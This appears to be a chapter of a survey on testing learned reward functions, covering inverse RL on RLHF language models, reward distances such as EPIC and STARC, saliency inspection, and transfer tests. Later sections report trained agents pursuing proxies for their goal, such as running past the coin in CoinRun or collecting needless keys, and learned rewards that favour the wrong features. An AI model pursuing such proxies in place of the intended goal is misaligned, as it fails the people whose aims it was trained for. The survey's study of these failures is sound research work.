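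The supporting evidence is slight. Wu and colleagues tried to predict each reward model's scores from the words in a summary alone, ignoring their order. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when the model scored summaries in the language it was trained on and 63% when it scored summaries in another language, so its scores depended only slightly more on individual words in the training language.

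A mismatch may have done harm with Tulu and Llama but not here because Malik and colleagues changed the network, while Wu and colleagues changed only the language. A multilingual network can represent a good summary similarly in both languages. Summarising may also be an easy case, since a summary that omits the main point is bad in any language, while ideas of politeness or humour vary more.

Later benchmarks test some of these changes separately. Malik and colleagues describe M-RewardBench, which extends the original RewardBench to many languages, and ReWordBench, which adds typos and paraphrases. They cite ReWordBench among work on the "surprising brittleness" of reward models. These benchmarks measure whether a reward model still ranks the answers it is given correctly. The PPO results showed that this is necessary but not sufficient for training.

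### Treating a language model as the demonstrator

In RLHF, the developer has the reward model. An outsider who has the finished language model but not the reward model might want to know what reward produced it, and some researchers have tried to infer it using IRL. They treat the finished model as the demonstrator and its answers as the demonstrations. They usually also have the model from before RLHF, which shows what the demonstrator would have written without the reward.

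If training fully maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, the result has an exact form:

P(answer after) = P(answer before) · exp(r / λ) / Z

Z is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

r = λ · log(P(answer after) / P(answer before)) + a constant for each prompt

Suppose RLHF raises the probability of a polite answer from 5% to 20% and lowers that of a rude one from 4% to 1%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.39 and −1.39, so the polite answer's reward was 2.77λ higher. This leaves the same constant undetermined as comparisons do, and it is just as harmless here.

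Real training stops well before this ideal point, so the ratio describes what training changed, which may differ from what the reward model favours. For example, if the reward model gives high scores to rhyming answers but the language model never produced one during training, the language model's answers would not reveal that preference. The recovered reward could then reproduce everything the first model learned and still mislead a second model that does produce rhymes.

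Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried the idea on two small language models, Pythia with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each one to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Then they inferred a reward from pairs of answers, one from before and one from after, by training a single linear layer to score the later answer higher by a margin. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. (The paper's abstract gives "up to 85%".)

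They also trained language models of the same two sizes on the recovered rewards. The table gives the probability of a toxic answer on a standard set of risky prompts. The last column uses a reward inferred from a language model whose RLHF had gone badly.

| Model size | Before RLHF | Trained on true reward | Trained on recovered reward | Trained on reward from a badly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
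| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the true one. The larger model is a weak test because even the true reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, which left little effect for a recovered reward to match. The method also used pairs of non-toxic answers from after RLHF and toxic ones from before, so the data already singled out toxicity as the property to look for. An auditor who doesn't already know what a language model was trained to do couldn't sort the answers this way.

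Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified sentences similarly well but gave them quite different scores, with some punishing toxicity heavily and others mostly rewarding its absence. They see this variety as a strength, since a user can choose the reward that suits the task. But it also means that the data were not enough to identify the original objective.

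### Measuring how much remains unknown

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group at Imperial College London, estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text, and each weight has a mean and a variance. A wide distribution means that many different rewards fit the data.

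The average reward ranked the answer from after detoxification above the one from before in 75.2% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. On a helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. They then trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the average reward from each round. With the reward from the first round, the answers broke down into fragments such as "Edit. And", and toxicity ended up higher than with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the answers were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. (The higher toxicity is the clearer sign of a faulty reward. The true reward was only a toxicity classifier, so it may not have penalised harmless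 fragments either.)

Accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the problem, since it was 76.0% for a reward inferred in one round and 75.2% for one inferred in five. But the measure of width fell sharply, from −196 to −897 on a logarithmic scale, and Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the later rounds made the reward more identifiable.

This calls for caution, because in exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same data into rounds doesn't change the final distribution. The narrowing must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation, which also gets more training steps when there are more rounds. The approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity that matters. Suppose insults and capital letters always appear together. The data then determine the sum of their weights, but not each weight. The true distribution stays wide, because a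 large weight on one can offset a small weight on the other. An approximation with independent weights becomes narrow for both, as if the data had determined each one. Testing the reward on a new language model that insults people in lower case would reveal the mistake.

Bou and colleagues also propose using the variance of the reward to flag unfamiliar text. This variance had a 0.989 correlation with the text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, since both measures grow as the features move away from their average values. Still, when the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords as markers, the variance distinguished marked from unmarked text far better than a toxicity score did.

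*Learning from Failures* (2025) claims to narrow the set of possible rewards by concentrating on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence. These pairs are probably the most informative. But in some of them the post-RLHF model's answer really will be worse, and a method that concentrates on those would learn from the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Recovering five known reward models

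Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five existing reward models and tried to recover each reward model from the answers. To do this, they gave a separate network several answers from before RLHF and one from after, and trained it to score the later answer highest. This method needs only samples of text, not the probabilities in the formula.

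The recovered rewards agreed with the originals on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 (the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 throughout). Beigi and colleagues then retrained the pre-RLHF model with the same PPO settings but the recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the retrained model's answers over those of the original RLHF model in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

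In a comparison of methods, the average true reward was 2.15 before RLHF, 4.55 for the original RLHF model and 4.41 for the retrained one, so retraining recovered 94% of the improvement. The KL divergence from the original RLHF model fell by only about half, from 0.046 before retraining to 0.024 afterwards, so the retrained model apparently earned nearly the same reward with somewhat different answers.

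Beigi and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. The resulting model scored 4.52, slightly better than training with a recovered reward. Inferring a reward adds little when the agent and the task stay the same, as with the delivery robot that only repeats its old trips. Beigi and colleagues want the reward so that they can inspect it.

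The Llama retraining experiments in both studies are closer to relearning than to transfer between agents, because the second model starts from the same network as the first. They are also less demanding than the half-cheetah test, since the starting model can already write fluent answers and the KL penalty keeps its outputs close to those answers. A harder test would use the reward recovered from Llama-2 to train a model from another family, and train a third model on the original reward model for comparison. If training went badly with both rewards, the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found could be the cause. If it went badly only with the recovered reward, the problem would be in how that reward was recovered.

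## Comparing and inspecting rewards without training an agent

Most of the tests described so far evaluate a reward by the behaviour it produces. That usually requires training an agent, which is slow and can be dangerous if the agent has to act in a hospital or on a road. The result also depends on the learning algorithm and the environments tested. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a wrong reward can pass such a test. A user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed until something blocks the way to A and the agent goes to C instead of B.

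Researchers who know the true reward can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training an agent. Gleave and colleagues do this with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when two rewards differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor, because such rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics.

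### Removing the shaping

EPIC first converts each reward to a *canonical form*, which is the same for every shaped version of a reward. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and landing in a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from both m(s) and the reward for leaving s, so the two changes cancel. The potential of the next state cancels in the same way, and the last term removes what remains.

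The two-room example shows the arithmetic. An agent in s0 goes to room x or room y and stays there, and the true reward is 1 for each step that starts in y. The shaped reward uses the values 9, 0 and 10 of s0, x and y as its potential, with γ = 0.9. Neither reward depends on the action, so there are nine possible pairs of states. For the true reward, m is 0, 0 and 1, and M is 1/3. For the shaped reward, m is −3.3, 5.7 and −3.3, and M is −0.3. The canonical value of the shaped reward for moving from s0 to x is therefore

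−9 + 0.9 × 5.7 + 3.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.3

and for the true reward it is 0 + 0 − 0 − 0.9/3, which is also −0.3. The other pairs agree too.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to x | 0 | −9 | −0.3 |
| s0 to y | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x to y (impossible) | 0 | 9 | 0.6 |

The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

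distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. Here the canonical forms are identical, so the distance is 0. Without the first step, the correlation over the nine pairs would be −0.36 and the distance 0.83, so two equivalent rewards would appear further apart than unrelated ones.

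The advantage reward subtracts 9 for the action L wherever L leads. Its EPIC distance from the true reward, by contrast, is about 0.59 if both actions are available everywhere and every combination of state, action and next state is equally likely. The advantage reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the source environment, but EPIC detects that it differs from the true reward without anyone having to swap the rooms.

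### How well the distance predicts training

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a version of the maze in which Fu and colleagues had moved the wall. They learned four rewards in the original maze and measured each one's distance from the true reward, using only transitions from that maze. Then they trained new agents on each reward in both mazes, with nine random seeds. They also wrote a fifth reward, *Mirage*, to defeat EPIC. The table gives distances for transitions collected by an agent acting at random and by a mixture of that agent and a skilled one.

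| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to the true reward's values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
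| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes, but it doesn't rank the good ones correctly in the changed maze. The reward fitted to comparisons was further from the true reward, yet its agents did better there than agents trained on the other good reward, and even better than agents trained on the true reward. These differences are small and probably come from training. Four learned rewards in two mazes are also few data points for claiming that the distance predicts how well agents will do.

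AIRL's state-only reward, which had almost matched the true reward in the original experiment, failed here even before the wall moved. In the original maze, the policy that AIRL trained alongside this reward scored −5.4, but new agents trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. The distance predicted this failure without requiring any new agents to be trained.

Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the goal does. A random agent rarely gets there and a skilled one has no reason to, so the distance between the two rewards is tiny when measured on transitions from either agent alone. On the random agent's transitions, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned reward is, yet agents trained on it were some of the worst. The mixture of both agents' transitions reveals the difference because the skilled agent gets past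 the wall and the random one then wanders off the path. Gleave and colleagues point out that testing a reward by training an agent has the same weakness, since any test that treats the reward as a black box checks it only on the transitions the test visits.

They also prove a bound on regret that holds under any dynamics:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × distance

‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K is large if an optimal policy for either reward often makes transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The bound approaches zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the advantage reward in the two-room example, K is 18 and the bound is more than 900 points, although an agent that starts in s0 can lose at most 9.

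### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's averages include transitions between every pair of states, even impossible ones such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward was never fitted to impossible transitions, so its values for them are close to arbitrary. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested EPIC on a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on the rest. In a task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.64, although agents trained on the partly random reward did at least as well as agents trained on the true one.

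Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), replaces the random next states in the averages with states that a dynamics model predicts. Its distance for the noisy reward was 0. For a neural network fitted to the shaped reward, which also trained good agents, the EPIC distance was 0.69 and the DARD distance was 0.03.

On a simulated robot arm, EPIC and DARD ranked two learned rewards differently. Agents trained on the reward fitted to reward values scored 82.3, while those trained on the reward fitted to comparisons scored 32.8. With transitions from a random agent, EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, but that gap is small given the difference in the agents' scores. With transitions from a skilled agent, DARD's distance for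 the better reward was 0.184, almost three times its distance for the worse reward on random data. Distances can therefore rank rewards measured on the same data, but no fixed threshold can establish that a reward is safe.

DARD is also less reliable when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as when a robot moves towards a goal a millimetre at a time. The true differences in reward are so small that noise in the learned reward can obscure them.

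Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics will stay much the same after the comparison. That is reasonable for checking whether a reward will work where it was learned, but transfer tests are also meant to check whether it works when the dynamics change. In the two-room example, going from s0 to y by L is impossible before the swap but essential afterwards. If a learned reward has an arbitrary value for that move, EPIC correctly counts it as an error.

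### A separate distance for each environment

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the dependence on the dynamics explicit. Their STARC distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) treat two rewards as equal if they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. This means ignoring S′-redistribution (moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action) as well as shaping and scale. One of their canonical forms is

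C(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, earns from s under the reward in question. The average E is over next states S′ under the environment's dynamics. The method then divides each canonical reward by its length and measures how far apart the two results are.

In the two-room example, an agent that picks L or R at random has an expected true return of 4.5 from s0. The canonical true reward is −4.5 for L, 4.5 for R and 0 inside the rooms. Under the advantage reward, the random agent's expected return is −4.5, and the canonical form is again −4.5 for L and 4.5 for R. The STARC distance is 0, which is correct because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in this environment.

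After the swap, the canonical true reward becomes 4.5 for L and −4.5 for R, while the canonical advantage reward stays the same. The two are now exact opposites, and the distance between them is 2, the maximum for this measure. Before the swap they counted as identical, and neither reward has changed since. A STARC distance computed in the source is therefore not a reliable guide to the target, and the experimenter has to recompute it with the target's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a real limitation, because the calculation needs only samples of what happens in the target. Those samples can be collected when the target is known, but not for a building nobody has visited yet, where EPIC's looser bound is the only one of the two that applies.

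In return, STARC offers a stronger guarantee for the environment in question. Suppose someone uses the learned reward to choose between two policies. The true return lost by that choice, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such lower bound. The advantage reward, for example, has an EPIC distance of 0.59 even in the source environment, where it does no harm. DARD was introduced without a regret bound, and rewards on impossible transitions can still affect it, because one of its terms pairs states that may have no possible transition between them.

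The worst case covers every pair of policies, including bad ones that no trained agent would adopt. A reward can therefore have a large STARC distance and still train an excellent agent.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. When the distances were measured in comparable ways, their correlations with the regret of optimal policies were 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Regret was calculated in the same environments whose dynamics STARC used, so the test couldn't show any benefit from EPIC's coverage of other dynamics. In larger environments, STARC distances have to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped version was 0.90 instead of 0, and the distance to its exact opposite was 1.71 instead of 2. These estimates were in the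 right order but far from the true values.

### When most transitions are missing

In practice, the reward values may come from a limited set of recordings. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses the example of a grid of 100 cells with four actions. Pairing every cell and action with every next cell gives 40,000 transitions, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring cells makes fewer than 400 of them.

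The usual approximation of EPIC adds up the recorded rewards and divides by the number of transitions a complete dataset would contain, so missing transitions distort the averages and shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, to which they applied 1,000 different random shapings. With complete data, EPIC gave one chosen transition the same canonical value under every shaping. The standard deviation of these values rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

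Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four averages to the canonical form so that most of the leftover shaping cancels within the transitions in the data. They prove an upper limit on the remaining error that is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. But they measure the error relative to the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms to DARD's four, which alone accounts for the advantage over DARD. The experiments are better evidence, because on two tasks with 20-by-20 grids, SRRD needed much less data than EPIC or DARD to identify shaped copies of a reward.

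Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify agents. They inferred many rewards from batches of each agent's behaviour, then labelled each new reward with the agent whose known rewards were closest. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. On intensive-care records with rewards from AIRL, for example, the accuracies were 63.3% for SRRD, 60.7% for EPIC and 57.6% for DARD. This test needs no ground-truth reward, but it shows only that rewards inferred from the same agent resemble one another, so an algorithm that makes the same error about an agent every time would still do well.

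### A reward for missing goals

A distance measures how far a learned reward is from the true one, but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for what was wrong by examining the reward's inputs. Their main example is a small grid world, which the agent sees as an 11-by-11 greyscale image. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move, using a skilled agent's moves and the true reward values. On moves like these, the network's output closely matched the true reward.

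They then made *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Computing the true reward requires locating the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers it in the image after. The network responded almost entirely to the second image. That suggested it was using a simpler rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. The two rules agree in the training environment because the agent can make the goal disappear only by standing on it.

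To check, Michaud and colleagues made up transitions that the environment would never produce.

| Altered input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | negative |

They also built a new environment with a goal in each corner. The learned reward was now about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise. It had the wrong rule but still passed the transfer test, with new agents trained on it doing almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Covering one of the two goals still left fewer in view, so it remained the best thing to do.

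Michaud and colleagues describe another environment in which the learned reward should fail. It contains an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. They predict that an agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn a true return of 0. They did not build this environment to test the prediction, but the first altered input directly supports it.

Inspection can also raise false alarms. In the video game Seaquest, a saliency map, made by blurring parts of the screen, showed that a learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step late, the learned reward depended on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but agents trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was present. Those scores were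 58% and 41% of what agents trained on the true reward achieved under the same conditions. The percentage rose largely because the true-reward agents' score fell from 1,746 to 934 without the display, even though their reward had not changed. Still, losing its main input clearly didn't make the learned reward useless. Saliency maps treat every change in output as equally important, but some large changes, such as shaping, don't affect an agent, and some small ones mislead it.

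### Later methods of inspection

Learning a reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree, can make it easier to inspect. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can make the reward perform worse, and instead explains a reward that has already been learned, whatever its form. It also lists work that simplifies a reward by replacing it with an equivalent one, which could help with shaping. In the two-room example, the advantage of 9 points is harder to interpret than a point for each step in y.

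Reward models for language models can be tested by rewriting answers. For example, to test whether a reward model favours long answers, one can lengthen an answer and see whether its score rises. Because rewriting may also change the tone or correct a mistake, earlier work described in *RewardExplainer* (2026) rewrites twice to correct for such side effects. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to propose explanations of a reward model's scores. It tests these explanations by altering answers in both directions, and uses the resulting changes in score to train the explainer further. The biases it finds guide the choice of new training data for the reward model. Other researchers look for interpretable features inside the reward model with sparse autoencoders, networks that break its internal activity into simpler parts.

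### Without a known true reward

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD can measure whether a learned reward is right only when the true reward is known. Michaud and colleagues note that people learn rewards precisely when they can't write the true one down, so these distances are useful for testing algorithms in simulations but reveal little about a reward inferred from a person.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to evaluate a learned reward when the true reward is unknown. A benchmark's creators could fit a reward to a very large set of human data and measure other rewards against it. If this stand-in were within 0.1 of the true reward, a learned reward within 0.1 of the stand-in would be within 0.2 of the true reward. But nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from a person's true reward. Researchers could also compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in a large group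 that agree. This helps against errors peculiar to one method, but it would not help with the driver who avoids a bridge because of a mistaken belief about queues, since every method that assumes accurate beliefs would infer the same dislike of bridges.

Inspecting a learned reward requires less knowledge than comparing it with the true reward. Michaud and colleagues could have found the fault in their grid world without the formula for the true reward, as long as they knew that an empty grid should earn nothing. People can often judge a single case like that even if they could never write down everything they want. Inspection may miss faults, and Michaud and colleagues warn against a false sense of security, but it can suggest where to look. For example, the large bonus on Nottingham's gated road in Google's route model is odd enough to deserve a check.

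## What passing or failing a transfer test shows

When an agent trained on a learned reward behaves well in a new environment, that alone does not show that the reward is correct. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, conclude that it does. In an early version of their abstract, they write that training an agent on the reward in a new version of the task "offers evidence of its transferability and validates its correctness". They leave the phrase out of the later abstract, but in their results they still call their rewards the "most transferable and correct".

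Passing a transfer test shows only that the learned and true rewards agree on the choices that mattered in the target tested. The experimenter measures the true return of one policy and finds it close to the best possible in that target, so any other reward that leads to an equally good policy there would also have passed. For example, Michaud and colleagues inspected a learned reward and found that it rewarded making goals disappear. It passed a test with two goals because covering one of them was still the best thing to do.

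In their theory, Gui and Doshi also use "correctness" in a narrower sense, to mean that an agent trained on the learned reward in the source visits the same kinds of states as the demonstrator, about as often. Many wrong rewards fit the demonstrations this well. Their formal definition of transferability has a similar gap. It compares the states visited by an agent trained on the learned reward in the *source* with those visited by an optimal agent in the target, and leaves out any agent trained on the learned reward in the target.

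For example, the two-room reward that falsely gives 5 points per step in the starting state s0 counts as transferable, because an agent trained on it in the source goes straight to y, as an optimal agent would in the target. But an agent trained on it in a target that allows waiting in s0 never leaves that state.

A learned reward can pass a transfer test partly because of what the experimenters added to it. In one experiment, Gui and Doshi learned a reward from two tasks in which a simulated robot feeds a person, then used it to train the robot to scratch an itch. Because the goal states differ, they added a fixed bonus for reaching the new goal. The robot scored −3.8, compared with −1.2 for an expert and −10.1 for the best rival method, which received the same bonus. The learned reward probably helped, but the new goal didn't have to be learned from the demonstrations because the researchers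 had supplied it.

They also report an encouraging correlation of 0.86 between the transferred reward and the true one. But in Tien and colleagues' own scratching task, agents trained on the learned reward nearly always failed, even though that reward predicted most comparisons correctly.

### When the uses are known in advance

An engineer could reply that rewards only need to agree on the choices that matter. Skalse and colleagues call unique identification "often unnecessary", since all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If a delivery robot will only ever work in three buildings, a test in those buildings directly shows what the engineer needs to know, and it doesn't matter what the robot would do in a fourth.

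This reply works as long as the list of uses is complete, but buildings and robots change. A later robot that can open doors has options that the tested one lacked, and the learned reward may score those options incorrectly. The reply also doesn't help a scientist who wants to know what the demonstrator was optimising.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that, in principle, two tests are enough to verify that an agent agrees with the true reward to within a chosen tolerance. The result covers all environments with the same states, even if their actions, dynamics, discount factors and starting states differ. The proof assumes that the tester knows the true reward and can build any environment, and that the agent always takes the best action under its own reward.

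As in Amin and Singh's binary search, the agent chooses between each state and a gamble on the best and worst states. Suppose a state's true reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. In the first test, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.65, so the agent should accept it. In the second, the probability is 0.55, so the agent should refuse. An agent that does both must value the state at between 55% and 65% of the way from worst to best. Each environment again tests every state at once, so two environments are enough.

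Moving a wall is a much less sensitive test than offering gambles, because most small errors in the reward would leave the best route unchanged. But to set the gambles precisely, a tester has to know the true reward of every state, which is possible in a simulation but not with a person.

### How much a pass should change the estimate

How much a pass shows depends on the rival explanations, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a reward from trips down the left corridor. This reward may be the true one for reaching the charger, a proxy for entering the charger's old room, or a reward for each step in the left corridor, which is tied to the old layout. Before any test, an experimenter gives these explanations probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

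The first test moves a wall so that it blocks the left corridor. Either of the first two rewards should send the robot down the right corridor, so each has a 0.9 chance of passing, with the remaining 0.1 allowing for bad luck in training. The corridor reward has a 0.1 chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the true reward after a pass is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

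The second test moves the charger to another room. Now only the true reward has a 0.9 chance of passing, and each of the others has a 0.1 chance.

| Learned reward | Before any test | After passing the wall test | After passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the charger (true) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Entering the charger's old room | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Each step in the left corridor | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

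Passing the wall test nearly eliminates the corridor reward, but the old-room reward is still twice as likely as the true one, because both are equally likely to pass. No number of further passes on this test could raise the probability of the true reward above one third. The second test would have been more useful even on its own, since a pass would have raised that probability from 0.20 to 0.69.

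The final figure of 0.80 depends on which rival rewards the experimenter considered. Suppose the charger has a green light, and half of the proxy's initial probability belongs to a reward for approaching green lights. The light moves with the charger, so this reward passes both tests as easily as the true one. The probability of the true reward after two passes is then 0.47, but an experimenter who hadn't thought of the light would still believe it was 0.80.

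### Agents that learn a correlate of the goal

Agents trained on the correct reward can still learn to pursue something else that reliably accompanied the goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in video games. In one game, CoinRun, the researchers trained agents with the coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they then moved the coin to random positions, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

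A maze game gave a similar result. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though they needed only half of them.

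These experiments concern learned policies, not learned rewards. The reward was correct throughout, and the agents scored badly on it in the test levels. When a learned reward is wrong, by contrast, a new agent can score highly on that reward while doing badly on the true one. The difficulty is similar, though, because two different objectives fit everything that happened in training. Langosco and colleagues compare it to the ambiguity in IRL.

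Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable to test whether the agents were heading for it or simply moving right. The agents went through the wall and kept going in all 114 cases where they reached it. Yet their value function, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different correlates of the coin.

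In one test with no clear right answer, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer cared about lines or about yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two. Someone scoring a transfer test has to decide what the designer intended before calling the result a pass or a failure.

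Randomly varying the training environments doesn't reliably prevent agents from pursuing proxies for the intended goal. In the grid-world experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained for a high average return on randomly generated levels still pursued proxies. Methods that choose levels where the agent's regret is high were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. An average score in a transfer test can also hide a proxy if only one target in a hundred distinguishes it from the goal.

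### A demonstrator who always chooses the worst option

The proxies discussed so far can all be exposed by a suitable environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains even after observing the demonstrator in every possible environment. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward R and a planner p, the rule by which the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward as p would treat its negative:

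(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Applying the opposite planner to the opposite reward cancels the two minus signs:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p always chooses the best action, −p always chooses the worst. In the two-room example, a rational demonstrator gets 1 point per step in room y, so it goes right for a return of 9 rather than left for 0. An anti-rational demonstrator loses 1 point per step in y and always picks the lowest return, so it also goes right, for −9. After the rooms swap places, both go left, and they will make the same choices in any other arrangement of the environment.

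An environment where the demonstrator's actions had more effect would have exposed the reversed reward in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, but this remedy assumes that the planner is known. The problem is worse when the planner is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward can then explain any behaviour, for example with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. If an agent has to act for the demonstrator without assuming anything about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, some reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour and gives the agent at least half the worst possible regret.

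Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate the rational explanation from the anti-rational one. A programmer can turn the first into the second by replacing a maximum with a minimum and changing a sign, so the two programs are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some useless explanations, such as a reward of zero combined with a planner that reproduces the behaviour, are close to the shortest available.

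They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify which behaviours are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This argument is informal and less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated explanation might still be the shortest one that reproduces it. The ambiguity between a reward and its negative doesn't depend on this argument.

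A transfer test that only predicts the demonstrator's behavior can't separate the two explanations, because both lead to the same prediction in every new situation. Even a test as good as the PROGRESA trial has this limit. Training a new, rational agent on the inferred reward can separate them, because the agent goes to y if the reward is 1 point per step in y, and to x if it is −1 point.

But someone then has to judge which room is the right one without relying on the inference under test. In a simulation, the experimenter can check the ground-truth reward. The experimenter could ask a human demonstrator, but the reply is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would approve of the wrong room. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply.

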